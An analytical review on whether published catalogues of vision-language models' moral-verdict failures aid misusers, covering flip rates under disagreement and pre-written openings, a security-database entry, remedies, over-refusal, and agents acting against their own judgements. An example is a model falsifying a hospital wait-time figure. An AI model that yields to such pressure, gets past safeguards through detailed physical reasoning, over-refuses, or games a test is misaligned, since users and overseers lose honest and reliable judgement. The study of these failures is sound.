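Repeated attempts have the opposite effect and lower the threshold. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 without the catalogue and 0.6 with it, which gives a threshold of 50%. A misuser who makes five independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, without the catalogue and 1 − 0.4⁵, or 0.99, with it. The threshold falls to 16% because a misuser who keeps trying will probably succeed even without the catalogue.

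### What misusers could already do

None of the six works on moral judgement measures p₀ or p₁. Their flip rates show how often a scripted method works, but p₀ also depends on which methods people would think of themselves. Researchers could measure p₀ by asking one group of people to change a model's verdicts without help, then give a second group the catalogue and compare the results. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is how well known the methods were and how easily they change models' verdicts.

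The evidence suggests that p₀ is close to p₁ for disagreement. More than two years before the papers on moral sycophancy, Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged AI assistants' answers to five sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge and mathematics, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites similar results from Laban and colleagues, who also found that the wording of the challenge matters.

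The weakness is also widespread enough that someone trying models at random would probably find it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only basic training on text, but it appeared in every version later trained as an assistant. When the objection named an alternative, as any objection implicitly does in a moral test with two options, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

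These experiments show that neither the method nor its general effect was new. But they used text and were mostly about facts, so they don't show how often a VLM would change a moral verdict about a picture.

The published rates may also be less useful to a misuser than they appear. According to *Room to Reconsider*, the effect of a challenge depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. A model with room to reason can use even an uninformative challenge as a cue to correct itself. Liu and colleagues allowed only one letter, and Rabby and colleagues asked for a letter and one line of justification. A deployed assistant that writes several paragraphs may hold its position more often, or change it for better reasons.

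The rates by topic and model are the part of a catalogue that people could not have guessed. Liu and colleagues spent about 200 hours of computing time on theirs, but someone interested in a single model would need much less. Divided evenly among 23 models and five kinds of pressure, 200 hours comes to about 1.7 hours for each combination on the 2,566 cases they report, or about four minutes per hundred cases. Rabby and colleagues needed no special equipment for their open-weight models, which they ran on Kaggle, an online platform for data scientists.

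A misuser could learn most of what matters from as few as 20 cases. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the most stable model had a flip rate of 13.8% under repeated disagreement and the least stable had one of 96.2%, which would mean about three flips in 20 cases for the first and 19 for the second. Detecting finer differences takes far more cases, but those differences matter more to a researcher comparing topics than to someone who wants one approval.

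### Approval and condemnation

A misuser usually wants to change a model's verdict from "morally wrong" to "not morally wrong". A flip rate also counts changes in the opposite direction, which don't help the misuser. Rabby and colleagues found that most open-weight models moved towards condemnation more often than towards approval.

InternVL3.5-38B, for example, had the highest flip rate on the photographs. It moved from approval to condemnation on 63.2% of them and from condemnation to approval on only 2.4%. It had initially condemned 22.6%, so it withdrew about one condemnation in ten (2.37/22.63). Ranking the models by the share of condemnations they withdrew gives a very different order from ranking them by flip rate.

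| Model | Flip rate on photographs | Share of condemnations that became approvals |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 40.9% | 33.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1% | 4.1% |

A misuser who chose a model by its headline flip rate would pick InternVL3.5-38B, although Qwen3-VL-32B, whose flip rate was a sixth as high, withdrew its condemnations more often. Finding the better choice requires combining two of the paper's tables, so absorption capacity matters even for a simple list of percentages. The last column is only a rough guide, because some of the condemned pictures showed acceptable behaviour and the models were right to withdraw those condemnations.

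Liu and colleagues combine flips in both directions in their topic tables, so a high flip rate on a topic doesn't show how many of the flips ended in approval of a wrong. Publishing the directions separately would help designers, who need to know whether a model is too lenient or too strict, but it would also correct the misuser's mistake. It is one of the few additions to these catalogues that would clearly raise p₁.

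### An entry in a vulnerability database

A catalogue can reach misusers who never read academic papers if someone else repackages it. Promptfoo repackaged the five perturbations from Liu and colleagues' paper in its public database. The entry matches all five and lists the paper as its only source. The company analysed the paper on 21 February 2026, within weeks of the preprint appearing.

The entry makes the findings easier to reach. Anyone can search the database by model name through a public interface that requires no account, according to Promptfoo's *Research Data API*. The entry also overstates the consequences. It extends them to automated systems that take unsafe physical actions, whereas the models in the study chose between two letters. It also lists ordinary access to a model or service as sufficient, although writing the start of a model's answer usually requires more.

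The entry does not confirm that the methods work outside the original study. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, its 985 entries summarise public research. People review each entry before publication, but none has been independently verified. The company warns that the models named are those tested in the papers, not confirmed vulnerable products. The entry's number is the company's own, not a CVE number, so it does not trigger the duties to repair that a CVE number can.

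Liu and colleagues said they introduced no new exploit techniques. A security company still listed their paper as a vulnerability, so researchers should expect others to reuse their findings without the original caveats. The entry doesn't show that anyone used the methods to cause harm. It also doesn't show that misusers gained more than defenders, because it includes the defences Liu and colleagues tested, and firms can search it as easily as misusers can.

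Promptfoo's main customers are also defenders. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the company to build its testing tools into OpenAI's platform for business agents. It said that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted those tools. Defenders therefore plausibly use such material, but OpenAI was describing the testing tools and didn't credit the database with any fixes.

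### Reported misuse

OpenAI publishes accounts of people it has banned for misusing its models, which give some idea of what misusers want. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases of social engineering, covert influence and cyber threats. In October 2025, OpenAI noted that groups behind such activity increasingly used several models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contained case studies of two scams, one attempt to target people in the United States and four influence operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reports bans in August for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

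In these accounts, OpenAI does not trace the misuse to a catalogue of moral failures. Many of the requests would not have required a model to change a moral verdict. In the scams OpenAI described in February, people used ChatGPT to translate messages, write advertisements and produce daily reports, and a scammer can get a message translated without getting the model to say that fraud is acceptable.

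The February report also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later documents from the same user suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort also used locally run AI models. People with such alternatives have less reason to learn how to persuade a particular model to comply, so a catalogue is less useful to them.

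In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Russian one had the greatest impact of any operation OpenAI had disrupted since it began publishing reports on them. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. A catalogue of moral failures would not have helped them write those reports.

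The lack of reported cases is still weak evidence that nobody has misused a catalogue. OpenAI's 2025 reports predate the two papers that measured flip rates under pressure. The company can observe only its own services, so its reports don't cover what other makers or public incident databases have recorded. Liu and colleagues tested open-weight models, which people can run at home without leaving a record for a company to find. Misusers are also unlikely to mention where an idea came from. Even when OpenAI finds an operation, it often can't verify the effects, because much of its evidence comes from what the operators typed, and some of the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had not caused.

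Let m be the probability, before looking at any reports, that someone has misused a catalogue, and d the probability that such misuse would have led to a report that named the catalogue. If no such report exists, and false reports never occur, the probability of misuse becomes

m(1 − d) / (1 − md).

If the starting probability were 20%, an invented figure, a detection rate of 90% would lower it to about 2%. A rate of 5%, which is more plausible for an argument between one person and a downloaded model, would lower it only to 19%.

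Makers of proprietary models could improve on this by searching their logs for the longer passages printed in the papers, which few users would type by chance. The search would miss paraphrases and prompts given to models that people run on their own machines, but a match would be the first direct sign that a reader had used a catalogue.

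## Whether designers repair the failures that are reported

How much misuse a catalogue prevents depends on how many systems people repair because of it. A repair requires a remedy that works, and the people who make or run the models have to apply it. The two studies that measured moral verdicts under pressure also tested remedies, with very different results.

### Remedies that add an instruction

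Liu and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining, so a firm could use them on a model it didn't make. They took the verdicts that pressure had changed and measured what share each remedy restored.

| Remedy | How it works | Changed verdicts restored, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy priming | A standing instruction tells the model to follow its safety policies and disregard misleading content | 21.62% |
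| Ethical self-correction | After the model answers, the software asks it to check the answer against its ethical guidelines | 37.57% |
| Reasoning-guided purification | The model restates the text and picture, looks for manipulative content, sets it aside and then judges | 31.08% |

In their abstract, the researchers write that such remedies "can partially restore moral stability". In the main text, they call them "largely ineffective". Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the second is the better guide for a firm. With an average flip rate of 40.3%, restoring 37.57% of the changed verdicts would still leave about 25% of all verdicts changed. (This is a rough estimate, since it multiplies two averages.)

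Even the 37.57% restoration rate may overstate how well the models correct themselves. They had only two options, so any second change restored the original verdict. The same models often changed their verdicts when a user disagreed, and a request to check an answer may have had the same effect. Some restored verdicts may therefore reflect this instability rather than moral reasoning. The rate covers only verdicts that pressure had already changed, so it doesn't show how many sound verdicts the same request would overturn.

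Liu and colleagues conclude that the pressure causes deep failures in the models' internal representations. But they measured only the models' answers, and a simpler explanation is that the misleading material is usually still in the model's input when it reconsiders. This explanation fits the finding that self-correction worked especially well against pre-written openings, where the model answers again without someone else's words at the start of its reply.

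### Remedies that change the conversation

Rabby and colleagues tested two remedies for disagreement. One, visually grounded reasoning, gives the model a standing instruction to rely on what it can see and has it write out the action, the moral considerations, the intent and the consequences before giving a verdict.

The other, called Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration, starts when a user disputes a verdict. The software discards the conversation and asks the model to judge five versions of the picture: the original with a reworded question, and copies that are slightly cropped, mirrored, rotated or higher in contrast. The majority verdict replaces the original one if at least three of the five answers are usable and at least 60% of those agree. A three-to-two vote is therefore enough to overturn the first verdict, and the 60% rule blocks only a two-two tie.

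| Model and test set | Flip rate without a remedy | With visually grounded reasoning | With fresh judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, photographs | 26.98% | 0.71% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 6.17% | 6.33% | 3.80% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, photographs | 65.59% | 13.69% | 7.04% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, generated images | 15.83% | 1.20% | 3.70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, generated images | 6.67% | 15.00% | 4.67% |
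| InternVL3.5-38B, generated images | 61.00% | 2.17% | 6.33% |

Fresh judgements cut the flip rate of InternVL3.5-38B on photographs by 89%, far more than any remedy in the other study achieved on average, probably mainly because the model never receives the user's objection. The remaining flip rate of 7.04% therefore cannot be sycophancy. It measures how often the model contradicts itself across slightly altered copies of a picture.

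The results for visually grounded reasoning are harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the follow-up message that disputed the model's verdict. The new version still disputed it, but included a reminder that disagreement alone was no reason to change the verdict. Real users wouldn't add that reminder. A firm's software could attach it to every message, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the reasoning.

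Visually grounded reasoning also more than doubled the flip rate of Qwen3-VL-8B on generated images, from 6.67% to 15.00%. Rabby and colleagues note that the better remedy varies by model and test set, but they don't explain the increase. The model already flipped fairly rarely, so the remedy had few flips to prevent. Reasoning through several steps each time may also have given the model more chances to reach a different conclusion the second time. A firm would have to test the remedy on its own model before relying on it.

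Fresh judgements have practical limits too. The software has to recognise that a user is disagreeing, and each dispute requires five more runs of the model. A user who states an opinion in the opening message, before any verdict, wouldn't trigger a fresh judgement. Fresh judgements are also based on the picture alone, so they would miss the wrongdoing in many of Lin and colleagues' cases, where it is in the text. And if someone has written a false background into the picture, all five versions will contain it.

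Neither group retrained a model. Rabby and colleagues cite earlier research that used further training to reduce sycophancy in VLMs, but that research did not deal with moral verdicts.

### Whether a steadier model can still correct its errors

A model that ignored every objection would have a flip rate of zero but would also keep every mistake. Rabby and colleagues report no accuracy or error correction rates after their remedies, so their results don't show whether the steadier models judged better.

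InternVL3.5-38B first judged 771 of the 1,264 photographs correctly, or 61.0%. After the user disagreed, it abandoned 473 correct verdicts and corrected 356 errors, leaving 654 correct, or 51.7%. It would have been more accurate if it had ignored the user, but all 493 original errors would have remained. With fresh judgements, the model changed about 89 verdicts. The reported figures therefore put its final accuracy between 54.0%, if all of those changes were new errors, and 68.0%, if all were corrections.

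Reducing flips can also remove improvements. On the generated images, Qwen3-VL-2B corrected 85 errors after the disagreement and introduced only 10, so a remedy that stopped nearly all its flips would mostly have stopped corrections. This isn't a strong argument for leaving the model as it was, because it had begun to answer "morally wrong" to 99% of the pictures and the labels on this set are doubtful.

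The trade-off was better for Qwen-VL-Max on the photographs, where it corrected 49.8% of its errors and reversed only 17.0% of its correct verdicts. It still changed more verdicts from right to wrong (168) than from wrong to right (137), because far more of its verdicts were right to begin with. A fairly accurate model is likely to become less accurate if it changes its verdicts in response to objections that contain no evidence.

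Some objections include evidence. A user may point out that the person in the picture is an actor, or that the child being pulled by the arm was about to step into traffic. A good remedy would let the model accept such a correction but resist a bare "no". Researchers could test this with some objections that identify a real detail and others that don't. Fresh judgements would treat both kinds alike, because the software discards the user's message. Visually grounded reasoning at least lets the model use the detail.

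### Whether makers act on published failures

The two studies tested each model only once, so they can't show whether its maker responded. The models that Liu and colleagues tested all came out before the preprint, so comparing versions of them shows how stability changed before makers had these flip rates. The table gives seven pairs of versions of the same or similar size.

| Older and newer model | Repeated disagreement | Pre-written opening | Invented background in text |
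|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B → InternVL3.5-8B | 26.1% → 34.6% | 78.1% → 57.9% | 53.5% → 54.3% |
| InternVL3-14B → InternVL3.5-14B | 25.3% → 30.6% | 28.8% → 4.9% | 48.5% → 63.4% |
| InternVL3-38B → InternVL3.5-38B | 13.8% → 17.3% | 64.0% → 34.2% | 49.4% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% → 56.3% | 89.3% → 66.8% | 37.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.4% → 69.9% | 89.1% → 83.4% | 41.2% → 49.7% |
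| LLaVA-1.5-7B → LLaVA-1.6-7B | 90.7% → 96.2% | 53.7% → 49.6% | 42.4% → 23.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B → LLaVA-1.6-13B | 71.3% → 64.9% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 28.2% → 24.1% |

Liu and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably steadier. Whether they improved depended on the kind of pressure and the model family. In all seven pairs, the newer model resisted pre-written openings better. The newer InternVL and Qwen models in the table resisted invented backgrounds worse, while the newer LLaVA models resisted them better. Under disagreement, the Qwen models improved, the InternVL models declined, and the LLaVA models split, with the smaller declining and the larger, LLaVA-1.6-13B, improving. LLaVA-1.6-13B therefore improved on all three kinds of pressure, as did Qwen3-VL-4B compared with the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

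Stability can evidently change a good deal while makers are working on other things, so if a model released in 2026 does better, its maker may not have been responding to a catalogue of failures. A model card, the maker's own description of a model and its tests, would be better evidence if it reported results on one of the moral test sets and explained what the maker changed because of them. The explanation matters because a score alone would show only that the maker had run the test.

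An older audit of face-analysis software offers more direct evidence about how companies respond. In 2017, researchers tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that identified people's gender from photographs. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. The researchers warned the companies, then published the results and named each company.

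*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the repair did not make the software worse for people in general. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.50%. These were roughly the named companies' rates in 2017.

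This pattern fits the idea that naming companies makes them act, but a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the study does not prove the audit caused the improvements. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's systems in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The named companies might also have already been planning updates.

The auditors named the companies and broke the errors down by group, but they had not shared the test photographs with the companies or the public when the improvements came. Their paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the set, however. The case therefore supports publishing model names and a breakdown of results more clearly than it supports releasing the data.

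Makers may have weaker reasons to respond to a catalogue of moral failures than to an audit of face analysis. A company could hardly claim that software was working as intended when it misidentified a third of darker-skinned women, but it can dispute a moral label that rests on a majority vote of a few annotators. Greater accuracy also makes face analysis a better product, whereas a model that keeps to its moral judgments when users disagree may please them less. Rabby and colleagues note that training on human feedback often rewards agreeable answers over truthful ones. The audited programs were also online services that each company could update itself, but a maker can't update the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

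### Training to the published test

When a test becomes public, a maker can improve its score without improving the model's judgement. It may train on the cases deliberately, or they may turn up among the web pages it collects as training data. Suppose a model would judge 80% of new cases correctly but has memorised the answers to half of a published set. Its score on that set would be

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

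Anyone comparing it with an earlier version that scored 80% would see a ten-point improvement that didn't exist.

Stability tests have the same weakness. A designer could train a model to resist the exact message printed in a paper and leave it just as likely to yield to other wording.

A maker that runs the test can also choose a flattering way to score it. IBM rebuilt the face-analysis test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. In the follow-up audit, the rate was 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

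Researchers can guard against these problems by publishing some cases and withholding others. If a model scores much better on the published cases than on the hidden ones, and the two sets are equally hard, its maker has probably trained it on the published cases. A program that generates fresh cases also helps, but a model could still learn the patterns of one built on 23 basic dilemmas, like Yang and colleagues' program. To test whether a model's answers stay stable under disagreement, researchers could write new objections each time.

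### Refusing too much

A maker can also reduce bad approvals by making a model more cautious, but the model may then refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Flip rates can miss this problem. Rabby and colleagues count only changes between two definite verdicts, so a fix that made a model avoid giving verdicts would lower its flip rate.

The best evidence on over-refusal in VLMs comes from *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), which asked 18 models only to describe pictures containing written instructions, half of them harmful and half harmless. Asking for a description is acceptable even when the instructions are harmful. In that case, the ideal answer describes the picture and warns about its content, which the researchers call safe completion.

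| Model | Refusals, harmless pictures | Refusals, harmful pictures | Safe completions, harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |

The two columns for harmful pictures overlap because the scoring method can count a safe completion as an indirect refusal. This explains why GPT-5-Nano, which gave the ideal answer more often than any other model, appears to refuse more than GPT-5. LLaMA-4-Scout had a high rate on harmless pictures mainly because it was confused and tried to follow the writing in the picture instead of describing it.

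Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, OpenAI exchanged one failure for another. GPT-4.1 refused to describe most of the harmful pictures. GPT-5 almost never refused, but it described 97.2% of the pictures without a warning and gave the ideal answer only 2.2% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat such descriptions as a safety risk, though the risk is small in this test because the pictures contain harmful requests without any practical details.

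Models that refused more were also less stable. Small changes to the picture or its language moved the refusal and answer rates of GPT-4.1 by more than 25 percentage points, while those of the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average. Part of this difference arises because a refusal rate of 3% can fall by at most 3 points. Still, the difference suggests that designers who make a model more cautious won't necessarily make it refuse consistently.

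Ren and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about the side effects of a moral repair, because describing a picture is a different task from judging the behaviour in it, and they did not test models before and after such a repair. A direct test would measure how often a repaired model condemns acceptable behaviour or declines to judge it. An automated moderator that made either error could take down a harmless picture.

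Ren and colleagues plan to distribute their data under controlled access because it contains so many harmful instructions. If that works, the cases would also be less likely to end up in training data.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

When the maker of an open-weight model releases a better version, each operator has to learn of it and replace the old one. Some will have trained the old version further on their own data, compressed it to fit their hardware or checked it for a particular job, and would have to repeat that work. Models others have built from the old version may also keep its weaknesses.

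A newer version of a model does not always repair the reported failures. InternVL3.5-14B almost never follows a pre-written opening to its answer, but it accepts invented background information more often than InternVL3-14B does. A firm that made this switch in an automated moderator would probably make the moderator worse, because people who post pictures can add a misleading caption but can't write the moderator's answer for it.

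Operators of old copies can add some remedies themselves. Fresh judgements, for example, need only changes to the software around the model, so a firm doesn't have to wait for the maker. These remedies protect a firm's service from misuse by its users, but they don't stop a misuser with a private copy, who can leave out the added software.

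## Whether a wrong moral verdict leads to harm

Fixing wrong verdicts matters less if they never hurt anyone. In the published tests, nothing happens after the model prints its verdict. A wrong verdict can lead to harm only if somebody uses the model to make a decision, the verdict determines what happens next, and no other check prevents the harm.

For a model that somebody does use in this way, let e be the probability of a wrong verdict, g the probability that the action follows the verdict, and c the probability that a later check catches the mistake. The probability that a case ends in a wrong action is then

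e × g × (1 − c).

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 30%. If a VLM moderator acts on every verdict without review, 30% of cases end in a wrong action. If a user follows an assistant's advice half the time, and friends talk the user out of 60% of the resulting mistakes, only 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, of cases do. The same flip rate can therefore lead to very different amounts of harm. Park and colleagues name content moderation, advice and robots as settings where VLMs increasingly make such judgements.

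### Image moderation

A wrong moral verdict leads to harm most directly in image moderation, because a platform can remove a picture as soon as a model flags it. Wrongful removals are also harder to catch than missed harmful pictures, because any user can report a harmful picture that the model let through, but often only the person who posted a harmless picture will notice that it has gone.

None of the six works on moral judgement measured what happened to real posts. They tested how models judge the behaviour shown in a picture, whereas a platform has to decide whether to allow the picture. A news photograph of a beating shows wrongdoing but may be allowed, while a picture advertising a scam may show nothing wrong. A model could therefore misjudge the behaviour and still make the right decision about the picture, or judge the behaviour correctly and make the wrong decision.

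When a user disputed the first verdict on a photograph, some models in the study by Rabby and colleagues moved mainly towards condemnation and others mainly towards approval. A change towards condemnation is useless to someone seeking approval, but it could help someone who wants a rival's harmless picture removed. It could also lead a platform to remove too much without anyone intending it.

| Model | Approval to condemnation, share of all photographs | Condemnation to approval, share of all photographs | Share of first approvals withdrawn |
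|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.21% | 2.37% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9.50% | 0.00% | 20.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 11.00% | 29.91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.07% | 8.85% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87% | 2.22% | 2.3% |

These totals depend on each model's first verdicts. InternVL3.5-38B first approved of 77% of the photographs, so it had many approvals to withdraw. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B first condemned 89%, so most of its changes were towards approval, even though it withdrew only a third of its condemnations and all of its approvals. Its approvals were therefore less secure than its condemnations, although the totals suggest the opposite.

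Several of the study's tables, taken together, also show which pictures the changes affected. InternVL3.5-38B came to condemn 799 photographs that it had first approved of. People had labelled the behaviour in about 458 of them acceptable, so by that standard more than half of the new condemnations were false accusations. LLaVA came to approve of 378 photographs, about half of which showed behaviour that people had labelled wrong. The other half were corrections, which would not help someone seeking approval for wrongdoing.

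Some models gave the same answer for nearly all the photographs, as they had for the generated images. After the disagreement, Qwen2-VL-2B condemned 99.9% of the photographs and Qwen3-VL-2B condemned 97.2%. Rabby and colleagues attribute this partly to a breakdown in the models' output, not to a change in moral reasoning. A moderator built on such a model would condemn nearly every picture that anyone disputed, but its operator would probably notice quickly. The operator could take much longer to notice a model that wrongly condemned one disputed picture in twenty.

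Users usually can't argue with an automated moderator, but they could if an appeals system passed their complaints to the same model. It would then matter whether a complaint came from the person who posted the picture or from someone who wanted it removed.

### What a verdict predicts about behaviour

A moderator's software can be written to obey the verdict, but a model that acts as an agent, choosing its own steps towards a goal, may not follow the verdict it gives. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, distinguishes the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to act on them. They argue that a language model's moral understanding does not predict its behaviour, and that current models understand far more than they act on.

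Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, only two used interactive scenarios, and only five included anything other than text. Nearly all gave the model a case in which the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. An agent has to notice for itself that a situation raises a moral question, so a high score on prepared cases may overstate how well it will behave.

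Recent experiments have measured judgement and action in the same model. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by reading and clicking through web pages. When shown a task's pages and asked directly, models that did not reason in writing said to stop in 62% to 73% of harmful tasks, but also in 38% to 44% of nearly identical harmless ones, so their judgement was already weak. While carrying out the harmful tasks, these agents almost never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful. Agents that did reason in writing recognised the conflict but still confirmed the action.

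*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of models' moral verdicts with their choices, and it covers small text-only models. Each of its 248 main scenarios has one version in which the model advises a third person on which option is right and another in which it plays that person and must choose. In one scenario, a hospital earns a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, judged that the administrator should record the true figure, but when it played the administrator, it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

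Among the scenarios where pressure had shown some effect on OLMo-3-7B's choices, the model chose an option it had judged wrong in 19% of those that gave a clear result. It did so in 10% when there was no bonus or other incentive. Temptation therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between the model's judgments and its choices. Part of the gap probably arises because the model reasoned before judging but had to act at once. The estimated effect of the incentive on this measure is uncertain and could be zero. On a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, the estimated effect is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 8.6.

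The gap also depends on how developers train a model after its basic training on text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same base model, showed none that the test could detect, so no single figure for g will apply to all models. Both models that had the gap acted more in line with their own judgement when they first reasoned about the stakes. But when following a written rule would hurt an absent third party, the same kind of reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards the rule.

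In these tests, the "action" was still a choice from a list. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) changed the internal signals behind language-model agents' safety judgements. This strongly affected whether an agent said an action should be blocked, but had a much smaller and less reliable effect on whether it preferred that action. If the same holds for moral verdicts, someone who persuades an agent to approve of a wrong may not get it to commit that wrong, and a designer who makes its verdicts steadier may not make its actions safer. But the experiment altered internal signals, and a persuasive message might change both the judgement and the action.

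*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), by contrast, offers some evidence that models would act on their moral verdicts. It asked six language models about someone who witnesses a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the culprit. The models usually said that reporting the crime was right. They predicted that people would often protect friends and relatives, but when asked what they would do themselves, their answers stayed closer to what they had called right. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents, so agreement between two stated answers is weak evidence about what an agent will do.

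### Robots that touch people

A robot can injure someone directly, and a VLM may help decide how hard it pushes or grips. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini pictures of a person and asked what forces a robot arm should apply. Some requests were for helpful acts, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and others were for violent ones.

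The models produced forceful plans for about half of the violent requests, although nobody had argued with them about whether violence was wrong. Asking for detailed physical reasoning was enough to get past their safeguards. A robot could therefore cause harm without anyone changing the model's moral verdict.

The researchers then added a short safety instruction based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or allowing one to come to harm. They tested it on two control methods, one that plans pushes and twists and one that sets grip strength.

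| Method of control | Harmful plans, before → after | Helpful plans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes and twists | 53% → 19% | 50% → 38% |
| Grip | 67% → 1.7% | 91% → 45% |

On average, the instruction reduced both harmful and helpful contact, but its effect varied widely between models. With the grip method, GPT-4.1 Mini still produced a plan for every helpful request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from producing plans for 73% of them to producing none. The instruction therefore need not reduce helpful behaviour, at least for simple requests like these.

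Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one grip request in a hundred is harmful, then over 10,000 requests the instruction would stop about 65 harmful plans and about 4,550 helpful ones, or 70 helpful plans for every harmful one. That might be acceptable if each harmful plan would break a bone and each lost helpful plan meant a missed massage. It would be harder to accept for someone who relied on the robot for care at night, a use Xie and colleagues have in mind.

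The study measured plans on a screen, and no robot touched anyone. The scoring was also crude, because any grip above zero counted as harmful or helpful depending on the request. A real robot might have motor limits that would stop a dangerous plan, which would raise c. But Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes flagged a request as harmful and still produced a plan. Even a correct judgement would not guarantee safety. *STAGE* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, warns that a robot can pass a check on the meaning of its instructions and still behave unsafely if it misperceives its surroundings or controls its movements badly.

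### Whether people follow AI moral advice

When a model advises a user, its verdict leads to harm only if the user acts on it. The newest experiment suggests that users may rarely do so when money is at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) found that people liked the AI's advice better, but that neither AI nor human advice changed what they did. Unlike most earlier research, it used live conversations, in which an adviser can respond to what the user wants. It also cites an older experiment with one-way messages, in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI.

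Experiments that measured opinions have found larger effects. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people hear others give a plainly wrong answer. Its 165 participants considered moral dilemmas after seeing responses that went against accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their moral ratings and other scenarios with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the neutral one changed nothing. The shifts were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and they had grown when the researchers checked again over the next two weeks. But the shifts did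 not carry over to people's views on punishment, even though that is a closely related judgement.

People do not accept everything an AI tells them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had participants talk to a language model that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Users may therefore notice a ridiculous verdict but accept a plausible one without examining it, and most wrong verdicts in the moral catalogues would probably sound plausible. Distrust also gives limited protection. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

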